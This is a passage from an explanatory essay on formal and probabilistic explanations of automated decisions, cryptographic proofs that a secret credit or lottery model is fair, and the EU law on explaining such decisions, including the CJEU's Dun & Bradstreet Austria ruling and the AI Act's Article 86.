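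### Explanations that are too long

An explanation with 300 pixels is correct but not very readable. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), a common criticism is that explanations can become too long to be informative because the guarantee has to hold without exception.

A probabilistic explanation allows exceptions. It guarantees the same decision with, say, 95% probability when the other features vary according to a stated distribution. According to *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), such explanations can be arbitrarily shorter than the shortest strict ones. But finding a minimal one is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, for which strict explanations are easy to compute.

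The reason is that adding a value to an explanation can make it worse. Suppose that each feature in the lender's tree is equally likely to have either value, independently of the others. These are the probabilities of refusal for different parts of the refused applicant's record:

| Values held fixed | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| none | 50% |
| permanent job | 25% |
| high debts | 75% |
| permanent job and high debts | 50% |
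| high debts and no savings | 100% |

Removing values one at a time is therefore no longer reliable, because an explanation may fail the test while a shorter one passes. Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem is easier for explanations of a whole model, which identify the features that determine its decisions on average over a data set. An auditor could use such an explanation, but a refused applicant could not learn from it which of her values led to the refusal.

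Another reply is to explain the decision in units larger than pixels. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) does this for networks that compare an image with stored examples. The explanation refers to similarities with those examples, which people can understand more easily. But the guarantee takes the network's computed similarities as given. If the network wrongly finds that a spot on a scan resembles a tumour, the explanation can be correct and still mislead a doctor. The proofs about the unmanned aircraft similarly depended on the aircraft's beliefs.

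Length is less of a problem for decisions about people, which often use a few dozen features at most. But a refused applicant might find a list of nine values, like the one in the German Credit example, hard to use, and may prefer to know what would have changed the decision. In the lender's tree, either lower debts or some savings would have been enough.

### Explanations that cover impossible people

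A strict explanation has to hold for every combination of the remaining features, including combinations that never occur, so it can be longer than necessary. Suppose that applicants with high debts can get loans only if they have savings, but that nobody with high debts has savings. "High debts" alone would then explain the refusal. Without the information that these applicants never have savings, the solver has to include "no savings" as well.

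Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring such constraints can also produce a very large number of redundant explanations. They propose explanations that take the constraints into account, and compare them by the set of cases each one covers. Users can state the constraints explicitly, or the method can consider only the cases in a data set. Vidal and Ferry describe a similar option for exact surrogates, which is to require a match with the original only in regions that contain data.

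The guarantee then depends on whether the constraints are true. An applicant who has both high debts and savings would be an exception to the shorter explanation, and the lender might approve her. Some constraints follow from definitions and are safe to add, such as the rule that a person's age at first arrest cannot exceed their current age. Constraints based on patterns in past data are riskier, because new applicants may not fit them.

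Even a correct explanation may leave out how sure the model was. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee covers only the predicted class. Suppose a model labels a patient high risk with a probability of 95%, and the explanation is "over 60 and high blood pressure". Another patient with the same two values will also be labelled high risk, but perhaps with a probability of only 51%. The paper proposes explanations that also guarantee a level of confidence. These may need more feature values, since they have to rule out borderline cases.

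## Certifying a model that its owner keeps secret

A solver can check a lender's model only if the lender shares it, and many model owners refuse to share theirs, as Northpointe did with COMPAS. Cryptography lets an owner prove a statement about a program while keeping the program secret. A lottery is a good first example because its rule is public and only the data are secret.

### The US visa lottery

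Each year the US State Department holds a lottery for about 50,000 permanent residence visas for people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. A computer puts the applicants from each of six regions in random order, and the department takes people from the top of each list. In May 2011 the department voided that year's draw because, due to a programming error, about 90% of the winners had applied in the first two days. Thousands of people who had already learned they had won lost their places.

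Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) use this lottery in *Accountable Algorithms* to argue that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. The program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so running it again would produce different winners. Someone who read the code could not tell whether the department had run it once or had kept running it until a favoured applicant won. For a learned model, the code may show only the training method, not the rule it produced.

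Publishing the list of applicants would help outsiders check the draw, but it could endanger winners. Some applicants suspect that the US government secretly picks its friends, and people who believe this may retaliate against winners. Replacing names with record numbers would not let outsiders check the draw, since the department could assign the winning number to someone afterward.

Kroll and colleagues argue that the department need not publish its model if it can prove what matters while keeping the rest secret. They combine software verification with two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, and with random numbers that no single party controls.

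### A lottery with ten applicants

Suppose ten applicants, numbered 0 to 9, compete for one visa. The department picks a secret digit d, and a public draw then produces a digit p. The winner is the applicant whose number is the last digit of d + p. If d = 7 and p = 5, the sum is 12 and applicant 2 wins.

Software verification can show that this rule is fair. For any d and any applicant, exactly one value of p makes that applicant win, so a fair public draw gives everyone a one-in-ten chance whatever d the department picked. The program that favoured early applicants in 2011 could not have passed such a check. But the proof does not show that the department used the verified program.

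A commitment works like a digital sealed envelope. The department joins d to a long random key and runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string, or find another file that gives the same string. The department publishes the string, and can later reveal d and the key so that anyone can recompute it. If the department hashed d alone, anyone could hash all ten digits and see which one matched.

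Before the public draw, the department publishes commitments to its program, its numbered list of applicants and its secret digit d, so it cannot later change any of them unnoticed. The secret digit also protects against a rigged draw, because whoever rigs it does not know d.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the department wants to show that it worked out the winner's number w correctly, while keeping both w and d secret. It can use a kind of commitment that lets anyone subtract the sealed d from the sealed w to get their sealed difference. The department opens only this difference, which is 2 − 7 = −5. The count wraps around at ten, so −5 equals 5, the number from the public draw. The department then opens w privately for applicant 2, and gives each of the others a proof that the sealed number is not theirs.

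Real programs need general methods that translate every step into arithmetic and prove the steps together. Proving a program this way often takes orders of magnitude more computation than running it. A dishonest prover also has a tiny chance of passing, so soundness is slightly weaker than with the verifiers in the first section.

| What the department might do | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| draw again until a friend wins | the commitment to d and the single public draw |
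| give a friend the winning number after the draw | the commitment to the list |
| run a different program | the zero-knowledge proof |
| add invented applicants | nothing in this protocol |

If ten of the twenty applicants were invented, the department would have an even chance of winning a visa to give away. Kroll and colleagues point to electronic voting methods that address this, but they consider the problem difficult.

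The protocol secures "procedural regularity", which means that the department fixed one rule in advance and applied it to everybody. The rule may still be bad, as it was in the Robodebt scheme.

### FairProof's certificate for each applicant

Nobody writes down a learned model's decision rule in advance, so there is no statute or design to compare it with. Instead, someone has to specify a property for the model to satisfy. Kroll and colleagues, for example, suggest proving that a person's credit score would have been the same if their gender were reversed.

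*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for neural networks. The bank commits to its network's weights once. Each applicant then receives a decision, a number ε, and a proof that both are correct for those weights. A person of any sex or race gets the same decision as the applicant if their other attributes lie within a distance ε of the applicant's. This is a local version of the individual fairness that verifiers check for credit models.

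A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into regions with flat faces, and its score is linear within each region. To find ε, the bank starts in the applicant's region and works outwards through the nearest faces until it reaches one where the decision changes. It repeats this for each value of the protected attribute and reports the smallest distance. Proving exact distances takes a lot of computation, so FairProof instead measures the distance to the infinite flat surface that contains each face, which can underestimate ε but never overestimate it.

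The one-unit network from the section on credit approves members of group 0 with incomes above 4 and members of group 1 with incomes above 6. An applicant with an income of 9 is 5 away from the first cut-off and 3 away from the second, so ε = 3. Everyone in either group whose income differs from hers by less than 3 also gets a loan.

As printed, however, the algorithm seems to miss the most important case. An applicant in group 1 with an income of 5 is refused a loan she would have got in group 0. Her income is 1 away from both cut-offs, so the algorithm gives ε = 1, when the correct value is 0. To fix this, the bank would also have to prove that the decision on her application stays the same for every value of the protected attribute, which only requires running the network once for each value.

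The tests used networks with two hidden layers and at most 130 parameters. Generating a proof took an average of 1.2 to 4.9 minutes per applicant, depending on the network, plus computation the bank can do beforehand. Checking a proof takes seconds, and the certificate for the German Credit data is only 43.5 kilobytes. Apart from the decision and ε, the applicant learns only how many faces the search crossed, which averaged 13 to 41.

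This method probably won't scale to much larger networks, because the bank has to prepare a point in every region before it starts, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units.

### Group fairness with OATH

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, check approval rates, and spare applicants the wait for a proof. Their method has three phases:

1. The bank commits to its model and to a set of cases. It gives each group its own pass mark, chosen to bring the approval rates together, and proves to an auditor that the rates differ by at most θ.
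2. When someone applies, the applicant and the bank exchange signed records of the application and the decision. The applicant sends the auditor a commitment to both. This takes about 0.23 seconds.
3. Later, the bank proves that the approval rates in its recorded decisions differ by at most θ. The auditor picks 3,800 decisions at random from each group, and the bank proves that these records match what the applicants sent and that the committed model made the decisions.

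Checking a sample is enough because falsifying a few records hardly changes a rate. To move the measured difference by one percentage point, the bank would have to falsify at least 0.5% of the records in one of the groups. The chance that 3,800 random checks miss every falsified record is then at most 0.995³⁸⁰⁰, about five in a billion. For a shift of a quarter of a point, the chance is just under 1%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many people apply.

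Separate pass marks for different groups conflict with individual fairness. If one group needs 60 points and the other 65, two applicants with 62 points get different decisions because of their group, and anti-discrimination law may forbid this. A bank could pass OATH's test and still be unable to give these two applicants a correct FairProof certificate with ε above 0.

Franzese and colleagues also assume that the bank, the auditor and the applicants do not collude, that applicants tell the truth about themselves, and that nobody invents applicants. The last assumption covers the same gap that existed in the lottery.

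### Larger models and recent figures

Running a large network inside a zero-knowledge proof is slow, so *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids running it on individual cases. Instead, it calculates an upper limit on the difference between the groups' average outputs, using the network's weights and population statistics such as the gap between the groups' average incomes and how much people differ from their group's average.

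The method treats the network's output, a number between 0 and 1, as the probability of approval. Many lenders use a cut-off instead, and approval rates can then differ widely even if the average outputs are almost equal.

| System | What it certifies | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | individual fairness around one applicant | 130 parameters | 1.2–4.9 minutes per applicant |
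| OATH | difference in approval rates among actual decisions | 42.5 million parameters, estimated | about 83 minutes per audit for a simple weighted-sum model; about 112 days for the largest network |
| FairZK | limit on the difference in average outputs | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |

OATH's times are for a million applicants. The 112 days include the initial certification and come to 9.7 seconds of computing per applicant, which a large bank might accept.

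*ZK-SR117* (2026) describes a system that certified the difference in approval rates on 32,768 real US mortgage applications from 2022. This required 32 proofs, each taking under 4 seconds to produce. The certified difference was within 0.3 percentage points of the true value on held-out data. A random number determines which applications enter the test, so the bank can't pick a flattering sample.

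### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers one committed model, one property and one set of data. A bank could get a certificate for a fair model and then use a different model, so later decisions must be shown to come from the certified one. FairProof includes a proof with every decision, and OATH checks a sample of decisions. Zhang and colleagues leave this step to other methods. The bank also has to publish its commitment where everyone can see it, or it could show different commitments to different applicants.

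The choice of property matters as much for a secret model as for an open one. FairProof, for example, can certify a network that penalises part-time workers, even if most of them are women.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that certificates based on data the owner knew in advance may not hold on fresh data. To prevent this, they require the owner to commit to the model before the auditor draws independent cases from the population. The owner then proves how the model performs on those cases.

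Suppose an auditor wants a model to be wrong in at most 5% of cases. With 10,000 fresh cases, the auditor can pass models with an observed error rate of up to 7%, and the chance of passing a model whose true rate is above 9% is below one in a thousand. With 40,000 cases, the 7% and 9% limits fall to 6% and 7%. Every new audit needs new cases, because the owner may have learned the old ones.

Luck and colleagues exclude FairProof and OATH from the vulnerable systems because both keep checking decisions while the model is in use. But their certificates cover only applications people have already made.

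### Certificates and surrogates for a secret model

An auditor can also send applications to a secret model and fit a surrogate to its answers, as Bastani and colleagues did with the diabetes forest. The surrogate shows roughly how the model decides, which a certificate does not. But the auditor has to trust that the answers come from the model used on real applicants.

| | Fairness certificate | Surrogate fitted to answers |
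|---|---|---|
| Applicant | whether similar people in other groups would get the same decision, but no reasons | a likely reason, which may be wrong in her case |
| Auditor | proof of the chosen property for the committed model | a view of the whole model, which may expose problems nobody specified but miss those of small groups |
| Public | assurance with almost no detail | a readable account, if the auditor publishes it |

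Under the bank's loan rule from the first section, a member of group 1 in income band 2 and job band 2 is refused. No correct certificate could give her an ε above 0, so she would learn that her group or a tiny difference in her bands could have changed the decision. The surrogate that ignores group predicts that she gets the loan, and she would see that this was wrong but not why. The surrogate would help her more if she wanted to know how to qualify next year, since it shows that the bank adds the two bands together and that moving up a band is worth trying.

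A very faithful surrogate is close to a copy of the model, so an owner who values secrecy has reason to limit the number of queries. The owner could answer a limited number and attach to each answer a proof that it came from the committed model. The auditor would then know that the surrogate imitated the right model.

### The objection to secrecy

One could object that this cryptography makes it easier to tolerate keeping the rules secret, when people have a claim to know how a bank or a state judges them. A certificate shows them only that a model they cannot read has a property someone else chose. In work that Kroll and colleagues cite, the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale call the transparency of scoring systems essential. A certificate might also weaken the pressure for disclosure, because a company could present it as proof that no further disclosure was needed. And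 if Rudin is right that readable models usually perform as well as unreadable ones, applicants gain little from the secrecy.

Kroll and colleagues reply that even if a rule were published, a person could still wonder whether it was applied to her. Secrecy can also protect other people's data, or stop tax evaders from learning which signs the tax office looks for. Commitments make later disclosure more useful, because a court can order the owner to open them and check that the code is what the owner committed to before the decision. If the owner refuses, the court can assume the worst about the code.

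The reply is convincing for the visa lottery, where the law fixes the rule and secrecy protects the applicants. It is weaker when secrecy mainly protects a company's business, an interest that European law weighs against the applicant's, as the next section explains. Even then, a proof could help someone who would otherwise be told nothing. If Northpointe had committed to its formula, it could have proved to Glenn Rodríguez what his COMPAS score would have been with the disputed answer corrected, without revealing the weights, though he still would not have known why that answer counted as much as it did.

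## A refused phone contract in Austria and what the law requires to be explained

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in court documents, because an automated credit check had found that she was unlikely to pay. Her attempt to learn why led to a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which tells national courts how to interpret EU law. The ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets out what a company must explain about such a decision and can be used to judge which kinds of explanation would be enough.

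### CK's request and the trade-secret defence

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. CK wanted this information from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the company that had assessed her credit. The company had given her a score and said that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered it to disclose more, the company went to court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret.

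In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the law. The company still sent CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, considered that it had done enough. CK challenged this in the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the company had to disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
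- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same calculation produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. The court had good reason to want such a check, because the information CK received showed very good credit, while the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month.

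### The CJEU's answer

The Vienna court referred the case to the CJEU, which ruled in February 2025 that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company must give this explanation even if its system is complicated. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show her which of her data the company used.

Under the ruling, a company cannot comply by just sending a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But the national court could find it clear enough to tell CK how much different data about her would have changed the result. If the actual assessment differed from the one she was shown, the company must also explain the difference.

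The CJEU ruled that a company that considers information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow this. It left the Vienna court to decide what CK should receive.

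### Four possible explanations

An invented scorecard shows how different explanations would fare. A phone company requires 50 points:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Every customer | 20 |
| Age | 0 below 25; 10 from 25 to 39; 20 from 40 |
| Time at current address | 2 for each full year, up to 20 |
| District | 0, 5 or 15 |

A 30-year-old woman has lived for three years in a district worth 5 points. Her score is 20 + 10 + 6 + 5 = 41, so the company refuses her.

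The formula is accurate and includes every factor that counted. If the model were a neural network with thousands of weights, sending its formula would clearly fail the CJEU's test. This scorecard is short enough that a plain description of it would probably pass, since the CJEU objected to complex formulas. That gives companies a legal reason to follow Rudin's advice and use models that people can read.

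A surrogate model may not describe the principles "actually applied". Suppose a surrogate approves everyone who has lived at their address for at least five years, and agrees with the scorecard for 90% of customers. It correctly predicts the woman's refusal, and implies that she would be approved if she waited two years. But by then she would have 45 points, and the company would refuse her again. The surrogate also leaves out the effect of her district, which may be what she most wants to challenge.

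A counterfactual statement describes what would have changed the result. If she had lived at her address for eight years, she would have had 51 points and a contract. This statement is short, true and easy to understand, and the CJEU said this kind of information could be sufficiently clear. If she has actually lived there for nine years, she also learns that the company's data may be wrong.

But the company can choose which counterfactual to give. She would also have reached 51 points if she had been 40 or had lived in the best district. If the company mentions only the years at her address, she doesn't learn that her age and district counted, although the CJEU requires the explanation to show which data the company used. The counterfactual that gives her the most useful advice may not be the one that gives her the best grounds for a challenge. For example, she can't change her age to get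 the contract, but she can object to losing points for being younger.

The fourth candidate is a proof that a protected attribute never affects the decision. The proof is trivial for sex, because the scorecard does not use it, and one sentence could convey the result. But the woman would not learn from it why the company refused her or which data it used, so it would fail the main part of the duty. It would help her decide whether to pursue a claim of direct sex discrimination, but it would not rule out indirect discrimination through her district.

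| | Accurate about the real procedure | Shows which data counted | Concise and intelligible | Helps her contest the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | yes | yes | no, if complex | perhaps, with an expert's help |
| Surrogate | only where it matches | may leave some out | yes, if small | may send her after the wrong reason |
| Counterfactual | yes, if calculated with the real model | only the data it mentions | yes | yes, on the points it mentions |
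| Proof about sex | yes, about one property | no | yes, in plain words | settles one possible objection |

The judgment directly supports only the entries on whether a complex formula and a counterfactual are intelligible. The other entries are inferences from its reasoning, and a court might disagree with them.

A combination would probably satisfy the duty better than any of the four alone. It would list the data used, explain plainly how they count, and give counterfactuals for each factor that could have changed the result. A solver could then confirm the counterfactuals. In this example, it would show that eight years is the shortest sufficient time at the address, since seven gives only 49 points.

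Such a check would also address the Vienna court's worry that a company might give a false explanation. The CJEU requires the company to explain the procedure it actually used, but does not give CK everything she would need to verify that explanation. An authority that receives the secret formula could run the check for her, and a zero-knowledge proof might let the company show that an explanation is correct without disclosing the formula even to the authority. The ruling mentions neither method.

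### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a second right, which applies when someone uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include credit, employment, education and welfare.

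| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | whoever controls the data processing, in CK's case the credit assessor | whoever uses the system to decide, such as the phone company |
| Human involvement | the decision must be based solely on automated processing | a person may take the decision, using the system's output |
| What they must explain | the procedure and principles applied to the person's data | the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

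The first difference in the table is smaller than it looks, because the CJEU held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. A credit assessor therefore can't avoid the GDPR by pointing out that somebody else refused the contract. The AI Act's right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so a person in CK's position would still rely mainly on the GDPR.

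The AI Act would matter more to someone whose application a bank employee rejected after looking at a score and other information. However, it would not cover a fixed scorecard written by people, because the Act does not treat software that only carries out human-written rules as AI.

The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, but it did not change the date for Article 86. The right to explanation has therefore formally applied since August.

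The right to an explanation under Article 86 may not yet help anyone in practice. The rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before that date, unless the systems' designs change significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, this exemption applies to the whole Act except its prohibited practices, and therefore to Article 86. A bank could then keep using a credit model from 2026 for years without having to give anyone an explanation under the Act. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. No court has yet settled whether the literal reading is correct.

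### Duties to test for bias

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Providers must also test the systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including creditworthiness assessments, as the law firm Cobalt notes. For AI in products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

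The reference to probabilistic thresholds suggests that the legislators had statistical tests in mind. A proof of equal treatment could still serve as evidence, but it would not replace a test of approval rates.

To compare approval rates between ethnic groups, a bank needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. A new Article 4a lets companies process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They may not give other parties access to the sensitive data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

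These conditions affect proofs and statistical tests differently. A solver can check whether changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity could change a decision without using any real person's data, because it varies the value in a formula. A bank could not, then, use that check as a reason to collect anyone's ethnicity. A test of approval rates usually needs real data, and the ban on access by other parties may make it hard for an outside auditor to repeat the test.

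### Progress of the technical standards

The AI Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards. Companies don't have to follow them, but once a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that a system complying with it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards, and their delays were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

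They will miss that target for at least some of the standards. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, was ready in December 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). But the public consultation listed in *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, did not start until September 2026 and ended that November. The first standard to appear in the Official Journal, on 14 October 2026, covers quality management.

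The standard closest to the subject of fairness is prEN 18283, on managing bias. Its draft opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes what it asks of providers:

1. They identify the groups at risk, starting with the grounds of discrimination in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.
2. They choose a fairness metric for each risk and justify the choice. The draft acknowledges that no system can optimise all the metrics at once.
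3. They decide how large an error they will tolerate before they begin testing.
4. They record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

The tests have to show that a system is acceptable, not just fail to show that it is unacceptable. Suppose a bank tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points in approval rates and finds rates of 50% and 47% among 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. These figures don't show that the true gap exceeds 5 points, so the bank would pass if its system were presumed acceptable until proven otherwise. But the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the gap is 6.7 points, so the bank hasn't shown that the gap is small enough. With the same rates among 10,000 applicants from each group, the limit would fall to 4.2 points and the bank would pass.

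Providers must test the data and the system's output, but the draft only recommends testing real-world outcomes. A company that sells software for screening CVs would have to check whom the software recommends, but not whom employers then hire.

Neither Napolitano's account nor the summary in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions formal verification. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, such as whether small changes to an input can change the output. Individual fairness involves similar mathematics, so a similar standard for fairness seems feasible.

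The draft standard on bias already calls for a metric and a tolerance fixed in advance, which make up most of the specification a verifier needs. According to DIN's summary, the standard covers bias that is unwanted under the provider's and deployer's own specification of the system.

Napolitano objects that the people affected will not see these choices. The bias profile goes to the authorities but not to applicants, and most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance. A woman refused credit could receive a correct explanation under Article 86 without learning which fairness metric the provider chose or how much disparity it tolerated.

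### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Even with a perfect explanation of how her age and address lowered her score, CK could reasonably object that a company should not refuse a €10 contract on those grounds. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer distinguish explanations from justifications in *Beyond Explainability* (2021). An explanation describes how a system reached its result, so it depends only on the system. A justification argues that the result is acceptable, so it has to refer to a norm outside the system, such as a law or a moral principle.

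A dispute over job advertisements on Facebook shows the difference between explaining a pattern and justifying it. In an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers in France to women 93% of the time, and those for mechanics to women only 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not asked for either sex. Facebook's owner, Meta, told the French equality regulator that its algorithm is meant to reach the people most interested in each advertisement, as a sports brand does when it advertises in a sports magazine. This may well explain the pattern, but the regulator found the system discriminatory in October 2025 because predicting people's interest did not justify showing men and women different jobs.

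A decision can also be justified without an explanation. The philosopher Alex John London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs help. On this view, good evidence that a diagnostic system is accurate may matter more than an explanation of how it reaches its results. The argument is weaker for credit because a patient and a doctor usually want the same result, while a lender can profit from an accurate model that treats some applicants unfairly.

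Some laws require reasons that justify a decision. German administrative law, for example, generally requires an authority to state the main factual and legal grounds for a written decision. A list of feature weights from LIME contains no legal grounds, so it could not meet this duty by itself. An execution trace of a benefit calculation comes closer, because it includes a reference to the legal text behind each step.

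The usual reply to the philosophical argument is that an explanation can be valuable without justifying a decision, because it helps people demand a justification. Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations to stand up for their own interests in institutions that have power over them. The CJEU similarly says that the main purpose of the right to information is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The woman with 41 points could correct a wrong address, or argue that her district is no evidence of whether she pays her bills.

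This reply is convincing where someone receives a decision, understands the explanation and has somewhere to take a complaint, but it relies heavily on the individual. CK won in court in 2019 and was still waiting for an adequate explanation when the CJEU ruled more than five years later, and few people would go to that trouble over a contract worth €10 a month.

People also can't contest a decision they don't know about. A woman who never saw the mechanic's job on Facebook had no refusal to ask about, and an explanation of the advertisements she did see would not have revealed the pattern. Global Witness found the pattern by comparing how often men and women saw each advertisement. For this kind of unfairness, a right to explanation has to be combined with tests that don't depend on someone complaining.
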